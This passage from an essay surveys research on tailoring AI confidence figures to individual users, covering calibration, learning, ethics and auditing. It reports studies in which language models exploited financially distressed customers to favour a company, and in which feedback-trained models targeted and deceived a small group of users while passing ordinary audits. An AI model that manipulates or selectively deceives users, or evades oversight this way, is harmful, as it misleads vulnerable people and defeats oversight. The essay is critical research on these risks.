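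Displayed confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), some participants' self-confidence moved toward the AI's, falling if they had started out more confident than the AI and rising if they had started out less confident. For people who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, this widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The formula accounts only for changes in how people read the AI's confidence. If a distrustful doctor sees 84% instead of 70%, she may also become more confident in her own diagnoses, which would make her more likely to reject conflicting advice.

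### One altered figure for everyone

The best experimental support for changing the confidence number comes from a study that changed it in the same way for all users. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* first drew on data from 246 people doing four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing American cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move their marker, which they did about half the time.

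The researchers trained one neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then searched for the displayed figures that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If the AI's log-odds for its recommended answer is *A*, the display showed

displayed log-odds = α*A* + β,

with neither α nor β below zero. This restriction ensures that the recommended answer never falls below 50%.

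The equation has the same form as the individual formula, with α = 1/*s* and β = −*b*/*s*. For anyone with positive sensitivity, keeping β at or above zero means treating their baseline trust as zero or negative. This constraint prevents contradictory displays, but it also rules out the downward shift that a trusting person needs. The search produced a large β, so the display jumped well above 50% even when the AI only slightly favored an answer.

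The researchers then tested the altered advice on new participants, 50 for each task, about half of whom saw the original figures. Among Americans, the altered advice improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. British participants did only two of the tasks, and it raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The combined American and British improvement was significant (p = 0.009).

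The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, while people answering alone were right on 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would improve their accuracy. The experiment shows that exaggerated confidence can correct a shared tendency to under-rely on good advice, but anyone who already relied on it too much would have seen the same exaggeration.

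The researchers say the method is not suitable for practical use. They think a system with an "oracle" for how a person uses advice could correct that person's biases exactly, but that no model of an individual is that good. They also assumed that people do not adapt to the altered confidence numbers over time.

### When an accurate figure is not enough

All of these adjustments are meant to make the person perceive the calibrated figure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can be the wrong goal when the person has information that the AI lacks.

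In this invented example, 200 patients may need treatment. The AI sees only their scans and gives half of them a 40% chance of needing it and the other half a 60% chance. The doctor has also examined them, and is doubtful about half of each group and fairly sure about the other half. Each cell covers 50 patients and shows how many of them actually need treatment.

| | Doctor is doubtful | Doctor is fairly sure |
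|---|---|---|
| **AI says 40%** | 10% | 70% |
| **AI says 60%** | 76% | 44% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the first 100 patients and 60 of the second 100 need treatment. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because 57% of the patients she is fairly sure about need treatment, compared with 43% of the others. But when both are confident, they may be reacting to the same misleading sign, such as an old scar.

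When the doctor is fairly sure, the best policy is to treat patients if the AI's confidence is 40% but not if it is 60%. No sensible doctor would discover this rule, because it means becoming less willing to treat as the AI's confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never does that. Under this assumption, the doctor's best option is to treat everyone except the patients in the top-left cell, which is right for 140 of the 200 patients, compared with 146 under the best policy.

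The table leaves out human alignment. An AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the true probability of the outcome never falls when the AI, the person or both become more confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that, with perfect alignment, a rational person can reach the best decision policy.

They also showed that a stronger form of calibration, called multicalibration, guarantees alignment. Here, the AI's figure would have to be accurate separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. When the AI's original figure was 60%, the system would show the doctor 76% if she was doubtful and 44% if she was fairly sure. She could then treat everyone whose displayed figure was above 50%.

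Multicalibration gives two doctors different numbers for the same scan if they hold different opinions, but each number is accurate for cases of that kind, whereas the 51% and 84% in the earlier example are deliberately inaccurate. The earlier formula could not fix this table either, because for anyone with positive sensitivity it moves the figures up or down without changing their order. A 60% would still look like stronger evidence than a 40%.

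### A figure that depends on the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and had to guess the color of a card drawn at random. They first stated how likely the card was to be red and guessed its color. Then they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red, as a percentage, and could revise both answers.

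The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, piles that were redder than the AI's confidence number implied tended to look blacker, and vice versa. A person's own impression was therefore misleading in exactly the cases where it could have added information.

A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way, but the displayed figure depended on the person's stated confidence. The researchers divided stated confidence into four levels and the AI's figures into five bands within each level. They replaced each figure with the average share of red cards in earlier games from the same level and band. Someone who had said 20% and someone who had said 80% could therefore see different figures for the same pile.

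This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12. It also raised the share of final guesses that matched the pile's majority color by about two percentage points. The evidence was very strong for rounds where the first guess was already the better one, but weak for other rounds. Groups that saw more representative cards did at least 15 points better than the least aligned group after a poor first guess. Those groups had better information of their own, so their results do not show what changing the AI's figure could achieve.

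The altered figure depended on what a person had just said about one pile, not on how that person usually read percentages or responded to advice. An overconfident player and a cautious player who both stated 80% confidence therefore got the same treatment.

A separate table for each player would require far more data. The researchers built the shared table from about 6,200 rounds played by 260 people, after excluding 42 of the 302 they recruited. That gave them roughly 310 rounds for each of the 20 combinations of confidence levels, while one person's 24 rounds would give about one for each. A system might need around 1,900 rounds from one person to estimate every entry to within ten percentage points from outcomes alone. The researchers could also use the true share of red cards in each pile, which has no equivalent in a hospital.

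Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, showed mathematically that alignment also makes a good decision rule easier to learn. Someone with four levels of confidence who sees any of 100 AI confidence percentages may have to learn the right choice for 400 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. In tests on records from the card game and an earlier study of AI advice, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still learn faster when alignment was only approximate. The result concerns what a learner could do in principle, and people may learn differently.

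Both approaches depend on people reporting how sure they are. The reports need not be calibrated, but they must reflect some of the information that the AI lacks. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied systems that assign each case to a person or an AI. They proved that such a system must identify where each of the two is better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. If a doctor's hunch about a patient doesn't affect her stated confidence, no adjustment to the displayed number can account for it.

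### The untested step

No published experiment seems to have adjusted the confidence figure for each person based on how they interpret confidence or rely on advice. The case for doing so is inferred from findings that people interpret the figures differently, that displayed confidence affects what they accept, and that changing the figure in the same way for everyone improved decisions on some tasks. None of these findings shows that a system can measure a person's interpretation accurately enough to correct it.

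*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) adapted the form of AI assistance to whether people were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, but kept the AI's confidence percentages calibrated. In an experiment with 159 people, both this personalized assistance and a standard design, in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, improved accuracy compared with no AI. Only the standard design significantly improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 90.6% of 128 people were overconfident, so a system that sorts people this way may treat nearly all of them alike.

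*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) considers changing the person's self-confidence instead of the AI's confidence number. It estimates that lowering self-confidence where people reject good advice could improve joint performance by 47.6%, and that raising self-confidence where they accept bad advice could improve performance by 51.6%. These estimates assume perfect control over how confident people feel, which the researchers call unrealistic. The 51% and 84% in the doctors' example rest on a similar assumption, that the system knows exactly how each doctor reads a number.

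A direct test would need at least four groups. The first would see accurate confidence figures, and the second would see figures altered in the same way for everyone. The third would see figures calculated from each person's own parameters, and the fourth would see figures calculated from another participant's parameters. If the third group did no better than the second, a common alteration would be enough. If it did no better than the fourth, the benefit could not have come from fitting the number to the person.

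## How people adapt to a display that adapts to them

Even a perfect estimate of how a doctor reads an AI's confidence percentages can go out of date, because she may change how she reads them each time she finds out whether the AI was right. A tailored display complicates this, because the system adjusts its figures to her while she is still learning what they mean.

### How fast people correct a misleading figure

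*Learning to Trust* measured how quickly people adapt to a display that does not change. Each of its 200 participants made 50 judgments about one of four simulated AIs and learned after each judgment whether the AI had been right. The AIs differed only in their confidence figures. All four were right half the time, so a person who always trusted or always doubted the AI would score 50%.

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
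|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People judged 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers to be correct in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. By then they were as accurate as people using the standard AI. The whole experiment typically took about nine minutes.

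Most people could learn that an AI's confidence figures were too high or too low, but many could not learn that a higher figure meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people shown these reversed figures were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of the people in each of the other groups.

People would probably take longer to learn to interpret real confidence figures. The experiment kept the figures for right and wrong answers so far apart that someone who knew the pattern could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, because the distributions imply that an answer marked 70% was right more than 99% of the time. With a calibrated AI, each outcome is much weaker evidence about how to interpret the figure.

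### How baseline trust and sensitivity change

The paper's model describes this learning with the two parameters from the previous section, baseline trust *b* and confidence sensitivity *s*. Let *d* be the displayed confidence and *v* the probability the person perceives. After each case, *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and both parameters change in proportion to the person's surprise, *g* − *v*:

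*b* ← *b* + *k*(*g* − *v*)

*s* ← *s* + *m*(*g* − *v*) × logit(*d*)

The learning rates *k* and *m* set how far one case moves each parameter. The trusting doctor, with *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 1, reads an accurate 70% as 84%. With *k* = 0.2, her baseline trust rises to 0.83 if the AI is right and drops to 0.63 if it is wrong. Since the AI is right 70% of the time, the average change is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.84), a fall of about 0.03 per case.

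The model's estimates for the participants moved in the expected directions. Average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. With the reversed AI, average sensitivity fell from 0.59 to −1.2, but this average combines participants who learned the pattern, who ended at −2.15, and those who did not, who ended at 0.01. The second group had apparently stopped using the confidence figure without learning to read it backward.

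People also learned different amounts from the AI's right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. The researchers interpret this as people learning most from the outcomes that best revealed the AI's bias.

### A correction that preserves the bias

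Now suppose a tailored display corrects for the trusting doctor's bias. The model's confidence is 70%, so the display uses the formula from the previous section and shows her 51%, which she reads as 70%. The AI is right 70% of the time, as she expected. Individual answers still surprise her, but the surprises cancel out, so her baseline trust stays at 0.8.

The tailored display has improved her judgment of this AI without changing how she reads confidence figures. If she then uses another system that shows an unaltered 70%, she still reads it as 84%. An accurate display would have misled her at first, but she would gradually have learned from her errors to discount the figure. This assumes that people carry their baseline trust from one system to another, which *Learning to Trust* did not test.

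The cancellation also requires the doctor to learn equally from right and wrong answers. If she had the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI, her baseline trust would fall by about 0.04 per case even though she perceived every figure correctly. With the rates for the underconfident AI, it would rise by about 0.08. Either way, the stored estimate would gradually become wrong.

### A profile that falls behind

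Suppose the doctor's experience elsewhere lowers her baseline trust to 0.3, but her reliance profile still records 0.8. She now reads the displayed 51% as 59% and rejects the advice, as in the previous section's example of a mistaken estimate. If she would have been right less than 70% of the time on her own, the correction meant to reduce her over-reliance has caused her to rely on the AI too little.

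This change could happen faster than the system can measure it. If the doctor saw accurate figures of 70% and learned the outcomes, her baseline trust would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in about 26 cases, assuming a learning rate of 0.2 and no change in her sensitivity. The system would need 75 or so judgments for even a rough estimate, so much of its data would describe how she used to read the figures.

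If she keeps using the tailored display and sees the outcomes, the update rule moves her back toward the old bias. She expects the AI to be right 59% of the time, finds that it is right 70% of the time, and trusts it more. Her expectations match the outcomes only when her baseline trust returns to 0.8, the value in the profile.

The same thing would happen to someone who started with no bias. If the system wrongly recorded a baseline trust of 0.8 for a doctor who took every figure at face value, she would see 51% on advice that was right 70% of the time. She would learn to read the figures as higher than shown until her baseline trust really was 0.8, and would then read accurate figures elsewhere as too high. People with the underconfident AI in *Learning to Trust* adjusted in a similar way, and their baseline trust rose to 2.5.

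Updating the profile more often would not solve this problem. Whenever the profile matches the doctor's current baseline trust, she has no reason to change and the system keeps showing the same figures, however biased she is. To remove the bias, a designer would have to leave some of the error visible. If the system corrected for only half of it, it would show the original doctor 61%, which she would read as 78%. Her baseline trust would then drift down toward 0.4, and the system could reduce the correction again. But she would overestimate the AI for a while, possibly with real patients.

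### Learning without feedback

People can learn in these ways only if they find out whether the AI was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people do not find out. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how persuasive it had become.

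When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they were persuaded 67% of the time by an assistant with a perfect record and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record did not make the assistant less persuasive. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, which a separate group answered correctly 47% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two options, so participants had little chance of spotting the assistant's mistakes themselves. Some earlier studies found that people could judge human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

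The assistants gave arguments instead of confidence figures, and five conversations is a short history, but the result suggests that a doctor who rarely learns the true diagnosis will keep the level of trust she starts with. A tailored figure can help her more than it can help a doctor who gets prompt feedback, because she is unlikely to correct how she interprets the figure on her own and her profile should stay accurate for longer. However, she is also less able to notice if the profile is wrong.

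### Early assistance and later habits

Changing the assistance can also change a person's habits. Swaroop and colleagues found signs of this in their second experiment, which switched some people from a random mix of help to a tailored policy after about six minutes. Among people labeled as not over-relying, those given the tailored policy accepted 41% of the wrong advice in the second half of the session, compared with 18% for those who continued to get the random mix.

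People with the random mix seemed to have learned to check the AI's suggestion, as people had in the first experiment. They accepted 55% of the second-best medicines but few of the wrong ones. People with the tailored policy varied more. Some checked the advice, some ignored it and others relied on it too much. The label was meant to identify careful people, but many who received it became less careful under the policy it triggered.

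Part of the difference may come from when the advice appeared. When the advice was wrong, the tailored policy always showed it to this group before they answered, whereas the random mix sometimes showed it after they had committed to an answer. But the first experiment suggests timing is not the whole explanation. Everyone in that experiment first had ten minutes of mixed help, and the people who did not over-rely then accepted wrong advice equally rarely under every policy, including the tailored one.

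Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the longer period of mixed help gave people time to learn to check the AI, and that they kept the habit afterward. The analysis was exploratory, and the two experiments labeled people differently, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

Ratings of the AI's helpfulness also depended on what people had seen early on. In the second experiment, people who did not over-rely rated the AI 0.73 on average under the policy designed for over-reliers and −0.03 under the policy designed for them, on a five-point scale apparently centered on zero. The over-reliers' policy hid all the wrong advice, so people could accept whatever appeared without checking it. In the first experiment, the AI was rated higher under their own policy (0.24) than under the over-reliers' policy (−0.15). A system that learned from users' ratings might therefore choose opposite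 policies for similar people because a few minutes of their early experience differed.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest tailoring assistance to the person's strategy, such as checking the AI or ignoring it, rather than to a single over-reliance label. The system would also need to record what help the person had already seen, since that help may have led to the strategy.

### Changes in self-confidence

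When people's self-confidence drifts toward the AI's, the change can last after they stop working with it. *As Confidence Aligns* reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged about 80%, while participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

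In the third stage, when people no longer had the AI, their average self-confidence was still closer to the AI's confidence than it had been at the start. Whether the AI had advised them, shared the decision or decided while they watched made no significant difference. Telling people after each case whether they had been right weakened the effect. With this feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's in the third stage did not differ significantly from the gap at the start.

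The change harmed most participants. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence level made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this relationship had almost vanished by the second (r = 0.06). However, everyone worked with the AI in the second stage, so the experiment cannot show how much people's confidence would have risen through practice alone.

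Lowering the AI's displayed confidence for a doctor who trusts it could make her less sure of her own diagnoses and more willing to give them up when the AI disagrees, in the same way that raising it could make a distrustful doctor surer of hers.

*As Confidence Aligns* proposes a different kind of tailoring, which would pair overconfident people with an AI that expresses less confidence. This could conflict with the formula based on baseline trust. If a doctor distrusts the AI because she is too sure of herself, the formula would show her 84% instead of 70% to make the advice more convincing, while the proposal would show her a lower figure to reduce her overconfidence. To choose between them, a designer would need to know why she rejects the advice and whether today's decision matters more than her future judgment.

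### Training the person instead

Another option is to keep the AI's confidence accurate and teach people to judge their own. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 241 people, who made income predictions without an AI. One group had to think of reasons each answer might be wrong. Another bet virtual coins on their answers. The third practiced on 20 extra cases and saw whether they had been right, along with a summary of how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

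Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration compared with no training, but betting did not. People found thinking of opposing reasons more demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their next experiment. Untrained people rated their confidence as more appropriate than either of the better-calibrated groups did, even though their confidence was less accurate. Asking people whether they need this training would therefore be a poor way to decide who gets it.

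The next experiment tested whether feedback training helped 117 people work with a calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time. Under-reliance fell and final accuracy rose, but over-reliance did not change significantly. When trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's.

The training may not have improved participants' use of the AI. The trained group had practiced on 20 cases with answers, while the other group had seen only a few demonstrations. Trained participants were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, and their accuracy did not rise significantly afterward. The study's measure of under-reliance counted every wrong final answer when the AI was right, so people who were better at the task would score lower on it even if they used advice no better. When the person and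 the AI initially disagreed, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

The training also led people to make more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident but wrong or unsure but right. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the AI before training its users. Altering the AI's confidence figures for each person could undermine the training in the same way. For example, a doctor who has learned to compare her own confidence with the AI's at face value, and who is 60% sure of her diagnosis, will reject the AI's advice if the display lowers its confidence from 70% to 51%.

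Training can still be personal. The feedback summary told people whether they tended to be overconfident or underconfident, so they could act on it themselves. In *Who Should I Trust*, by contrast, some users doubted the system's estimate of how likely they were to be right, which made the method less effective. Ma and colleagues suggest that future training could use different exercises for different people and teach them to interpret the AI's confidence. *Learning to Trust* suggests that people may be able to learn this interpretation from outcomes alone, at least when the confidence figures follow a simple pattern.

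### A cautious display that taught people

An altered figure might also work as training. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images, seeing the correct answer after each, then 100 seeing an AI's prediction after each. They then took a test with neither answers nor AI.

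Everyone saw predictions from the same neural network, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the cautious figures became better calibrated. These participants were far too certain at the start. The curve fitted to their answers, ignoring a slight overall bias, implies that cells they rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts only about 65% of the time. By the final test, that share had risen to about 77%. The group's calibration error, measured as a mean squared difference, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed.

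Accuracy in recognizing blasts rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, so the cautious figures gave people no special advantage there. People had mostly become less certain about everything, which helped because they had been too certain before. Further analysis found no sign that they had learned which cells deserved more certainty. This fits the finding in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence moves toward the AI's, except that here the AI's caution brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

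*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* supports choosing a display to suit its users as a whole, but not yet to suit each individual. Everyone in a group saw the same version of the AI's predictions, and the system never used a participant's answers to decide what to show. A cautious display may simply be a good default for novices, who tend to be overconfident. It might make a cautious person underconfident, but the study did not report separate results for such people. The paper mentions adjusting the figures to each learner only as a possible next step.

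The experiment also did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because people saw the AI's prediction only after giving their own answer and could not change that answer. Better calibration might help people decide when to accept advice, but the confidence figures that best help them learn may not be the ones that best help them make decisions with the AI. Exaggerated confidence improved the decisions people made with advice in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, whereas understated confidence in the blood-cell experiment improved the judgments people later made alone.

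The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labeling any version altered for teaching. Labeling may affect how well the teaching works, since a learner who knows that the figures are deliberately cautious might discount them. The participants knew that the AI was about 94% accurate, but the experiment did not test what would happen if they also knew that its figures understated this.

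## Whether tailoring makes the management of individual beliefs more worrying

To show a doctor a confidence figure that she will interpret correctly, a system has to predict what she will believe when she sees it, so it needs a model of how readily she believes what it tells her. The worry is that the system's owner could use this model just as effectively to instill any other belief in her.

A company could use the formula for altering the confidence figure to mislead users by changing only one input, the belief the formula aims to produce. This target is normally the model's confidence, so a diagnosis with 70% model confidence appears as 51% to the trusting doctor and 84% to the distrustful one. If the company wanted both doctors to feel 90% sure of the same diagnosis, it could enter 90% instead. With the same estimates of their baseline trust, the formula would then show 80% to the trusting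 doctor and 95% to the distrustful one, so the doctor who is easier to mislead would see the smaller exaggeration.

Any altered figure misstates the AI's confidence, whether or not it is tailored to the user. Tailoring is more worrying only if it raises a further objection beyond this one about honesty.

### One model of behavior, opposite goals

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used the same models of human behavior to help people and to mislead them, by altering explanations instead of confidence figures. Participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and scored how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

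Li and Yin trained a small neural network for each task on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The network predicted what a person would decide after seeing a given case, recommendation and explanation, and was right 65% to 79% of the time. Li and Yin then searched for the scores most likely to produce a chosen decision. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI's actual reasoning. The only constraint was that the sum of the scores had to support the AI's recommendation.

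In the harmful version, the altered explanations were meant to steer people toward decisions that favored one group over another, such as judging men to be high earners and women low earners, or Black defendants likely to reoffend and white defendants unlikely to. Compared with standard explanations, they significantly widened the gap in error rates between groups in three of the four tasks, on one of the two measures. The effect in the fourth, the toxicity task, was only marginally significant.

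In the helpful version, the chosen decision came from a method that combines human and AI judgments. These explanations significantly improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Li and Yin changed only the target between the two versions. But their networks had no information about individual users, so everyone in a group saw the same altered explanation for a given case. The experiments show that a model of average behavior can serve opposite goals, but not that a model of one person would be more powerful.

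Research gives mixed evidence on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and personalized messages outperformed generic ones, but tailoring political messages to individuals added little.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether AI assistants exploit what customers tell them. They had 15 language models act as a company's chat assistant in 540 invented scenarios, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended by itself, then told it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice.

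Each customer message had a matched version that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to take the company's option. Among the nine open-source models, a customer's money trouble raised the rate of this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than the matched statement did, and distress raised it by 6.7 points more.

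But the models exploited customers who said they lacked knowledge 3.4 points less than customers who said the opposite. Of the vulnerabilities tested, low knowledge is probably the closest to credulity, so the result gives no reason to assume that a model will target the people who are easiest to mislead. The customers were synthetic, the researchers gave the models their goal, and nobody measured whether real people would follow the advice.

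### True cues, withheld information and altered figures

The moral objection depends on what the system changes. Suppose it shows the trusting doctor a genuine reason why a diagnosis might be wrong. Everything on her screen is true, and she can judge the reason for herself. The reason would be no weaker if she learned why the system showed it to her.

A selection of true cues can still mislead. If one doctor sees only reasons to doubt a diagnosis and another sees only reasons to accept it, both get a one-sided view. The wording of a response can also affect beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate their beliefs on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs, but fewer people reversed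 their position. The responses were not tailored to readers, but the result suggests that a system designed to persuade might do best with a moderate tone, which an auditor looking only for exaggerated confidence would miss.

Withholding true information gives the doctor less chance to judge for herself. A system might hide uncertain advice from someone who tends to accept it, or hide an explanation that would make her too trusting. Even if everything on the screen is true, she may draw a false conclusion from what is missing. If she is used to seeing warnings, she may assume that a case without one is safe. Srinivasan and Thomason discuss this problem as "selective transparency". They note that researchers have long treated explanations as essential to accountability, even though explanations can increase over-reliance. They conclude that selective transparency will not suit every setting.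 A button that reveals the hidden material would answer much of the objection, provided people know it is there.

An altered confidence figure is different because the report itself is false. If the screen gives the AI's confidence as 51% when the model's confidence is 70%, the doctor has been misinformed, even if she ends up with the right belief about the diagnosis. In their ethical statement, Srinivasan and Thomason reject using models of trust to manipulate people by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs, and they ask designers to tell users that the assistant is modeling their trust. An unlabeled 51% would conflict with both requirements, and the "AI is thinking" message would also conflict with the first.

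In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) leave open whether displayed confidence should always match accuracy or whether developers should be free to alter it with good intentions. They warn that adjusting confidence to a user's trust could lead people into harmful choices, especially when the stakes are high or someone has a vested interest, and they call for an industry standard.

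### What individual figures take away

A percentage normally means the same thing to everyone who sees it. If confidence figures are tailored, someone who reads in a patient's record that the AI was "84% confident" cannot interpret the figure without knowing which user saw it.

Colleagues can undo the correction by sharing their figures. Suppose the accurate figure is 70%, but the display shows the trusting doctor 51% and the distrustful doctor 84%. If they tell each other what they saw, the distrustful doctor reads 51% as 32%, and the trusting doctor reads 84% as 92%. Both are then further from the truth than if the display had shown them 70%, which the distrustful doctor would have read as 51% and the trusting doctor as 84%.

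Colleagues also lose a way to check the AI. If answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, one doctor with ten such cases might see seven or eight correct answers and blame bad luck. Ten doctors who combined 100 such cases and found 75 correct answers would know something was wrong. But if each doctor's 90% stands for a different model confidence, they learn much less from the combined count. However, two doctors who open the same case on their own screens will immediately see different figures, so tailoring is hardest to discover where people work alone on separate cases.

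Tailoring also makes mistakes harder to find. If a designer alters the figure in the same way for everyone, an error should show up in the overall results, but an error in one reliance profile affects only one doctor and her patients. Even if the system had the 75 or so judgments per doctor discussed earlier, about 5% of its estimates of baseline trust would be off by more than 0.5, which is enough to reverse some decisions. In a hospital with 200 doctors, that would be about ten people, who would have no obvious way of knowing that their estimates were wrong.

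This argument is about who bears the errors and who can find them, and it also applies to tailored cues and assistance. If the system mislabels a doctor's reliance habits, her screen may not show what advice she has lost or why.

### An audit that averages the problem away

The usual test of a confidence display is to collect all the answers marked 70% and check whether about 70% of them were right. Tailored figures can nearly pass this test even when they are badly wrong for every user.

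Suppose the AI is calibrated, and half of the users have a baseline trust of +0.8 and the other half −0.8. The system lowers the figure for trusting users, so a displayed 70% means the model's confidence is 84%. It raises the figure for distrustful users, so for them a displayed 70% means 51%. If both groups contribute the same number of answers displayed at 70%, the auditor finds that 67.5% of those answers are correct.

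| Displayed confidence | Accuracy for trusting users | Accuracy for distrustful users | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 51% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 64% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% | 88% |

The auditor would conclude that the display was slightly overconfident. The auditor would need more than 1,300 answers for a 95% confidence interval around 67.5% to exclude 70%. If the auditor separated the groups, fewer than 30 answers from either group would be enough.

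The errors cancel this neatly only because the groups are the same size. If three-quarters of the answers came from trusting users, the pooled accuracy at a displayed confidence of 70% would be about 76%, so the AI would appear underconfident. That would at least prompt questions, but it would still hide how far off the figures were for distrustful users.

An auditor with access to the system's records could find the problem by comparing the model's confidence with the confidence displayed to each person. An outside auditor could compare the confidence displayed for the same case across accounts with different histories, much as Jiang and colleagues compared customer messages that differed by one sentence. A new account would be a poor test because the system would have no history to adjust to.

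Training can also produce behavior that doesn't show up in averages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained on ratings from users, some of whom would approve of harmful responses. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, a model learned to recognize them from their earlier messages and behaved harmfully toward them, while behaving appropriately toward most other people. An auditor who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing the targeted group altogether.

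Automated detectors can have the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognize assistants that exploited a customer's situation. The detectors missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative responses that open-source models gave to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% in matched control conversations. The researchers suggest that sympathetic and exploitative responses to a vulnerable person use many of the same words. A single accuracy figure could therefore hide a detector's worse performance for the people who most need protection.

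### Human advisers, accurate beliefs and consent

People often adjust what they say to their listeners, and most of us think this is good communication. A senior doctor may stress her doubts to a trainee who believes everything she says, and sound more encouraging to one who second-guesses her. This is a good defense of choosing which true cues to show each person, but a weaker one of altering the figures. If the doctor believed a diagnosis was 70% likely, and told one trainee 51% and the other 84%, both would have reason to feel deceived when they found out. They could at least ask her why she did it, and they would probably know something about her motives.

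A defender of altered figures can reply that the trainees' beliefs matter more than the words. Both trainees would end up thinking the diagnosis was 70% likely, as the senior doctor does, so the altered figure is like a translation for someone who uses words differently. This comparison has some force if the system has correctly identified a stable misreading. If it has mistaken justified caution for misreading, the altered figure replaces a true belief with a false one. Even when the system is right about the doctor using it, she comes to believe falsely that the AI is 51% confident. She may write that figure in a patient's record or use it in a calculation, where her usual misreading will not correct it.

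Leaving the figure alone has drawbacks too, since the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, even with calibrated confidence. A designer who knows that an accurate figure misleads some people is still responsible for that effect. This is a good reason to help those people, but training, clearer wording and personal cues could do so without a false figure. An accurate figure also lets people learn from outcomes and compare notes with colleagues.

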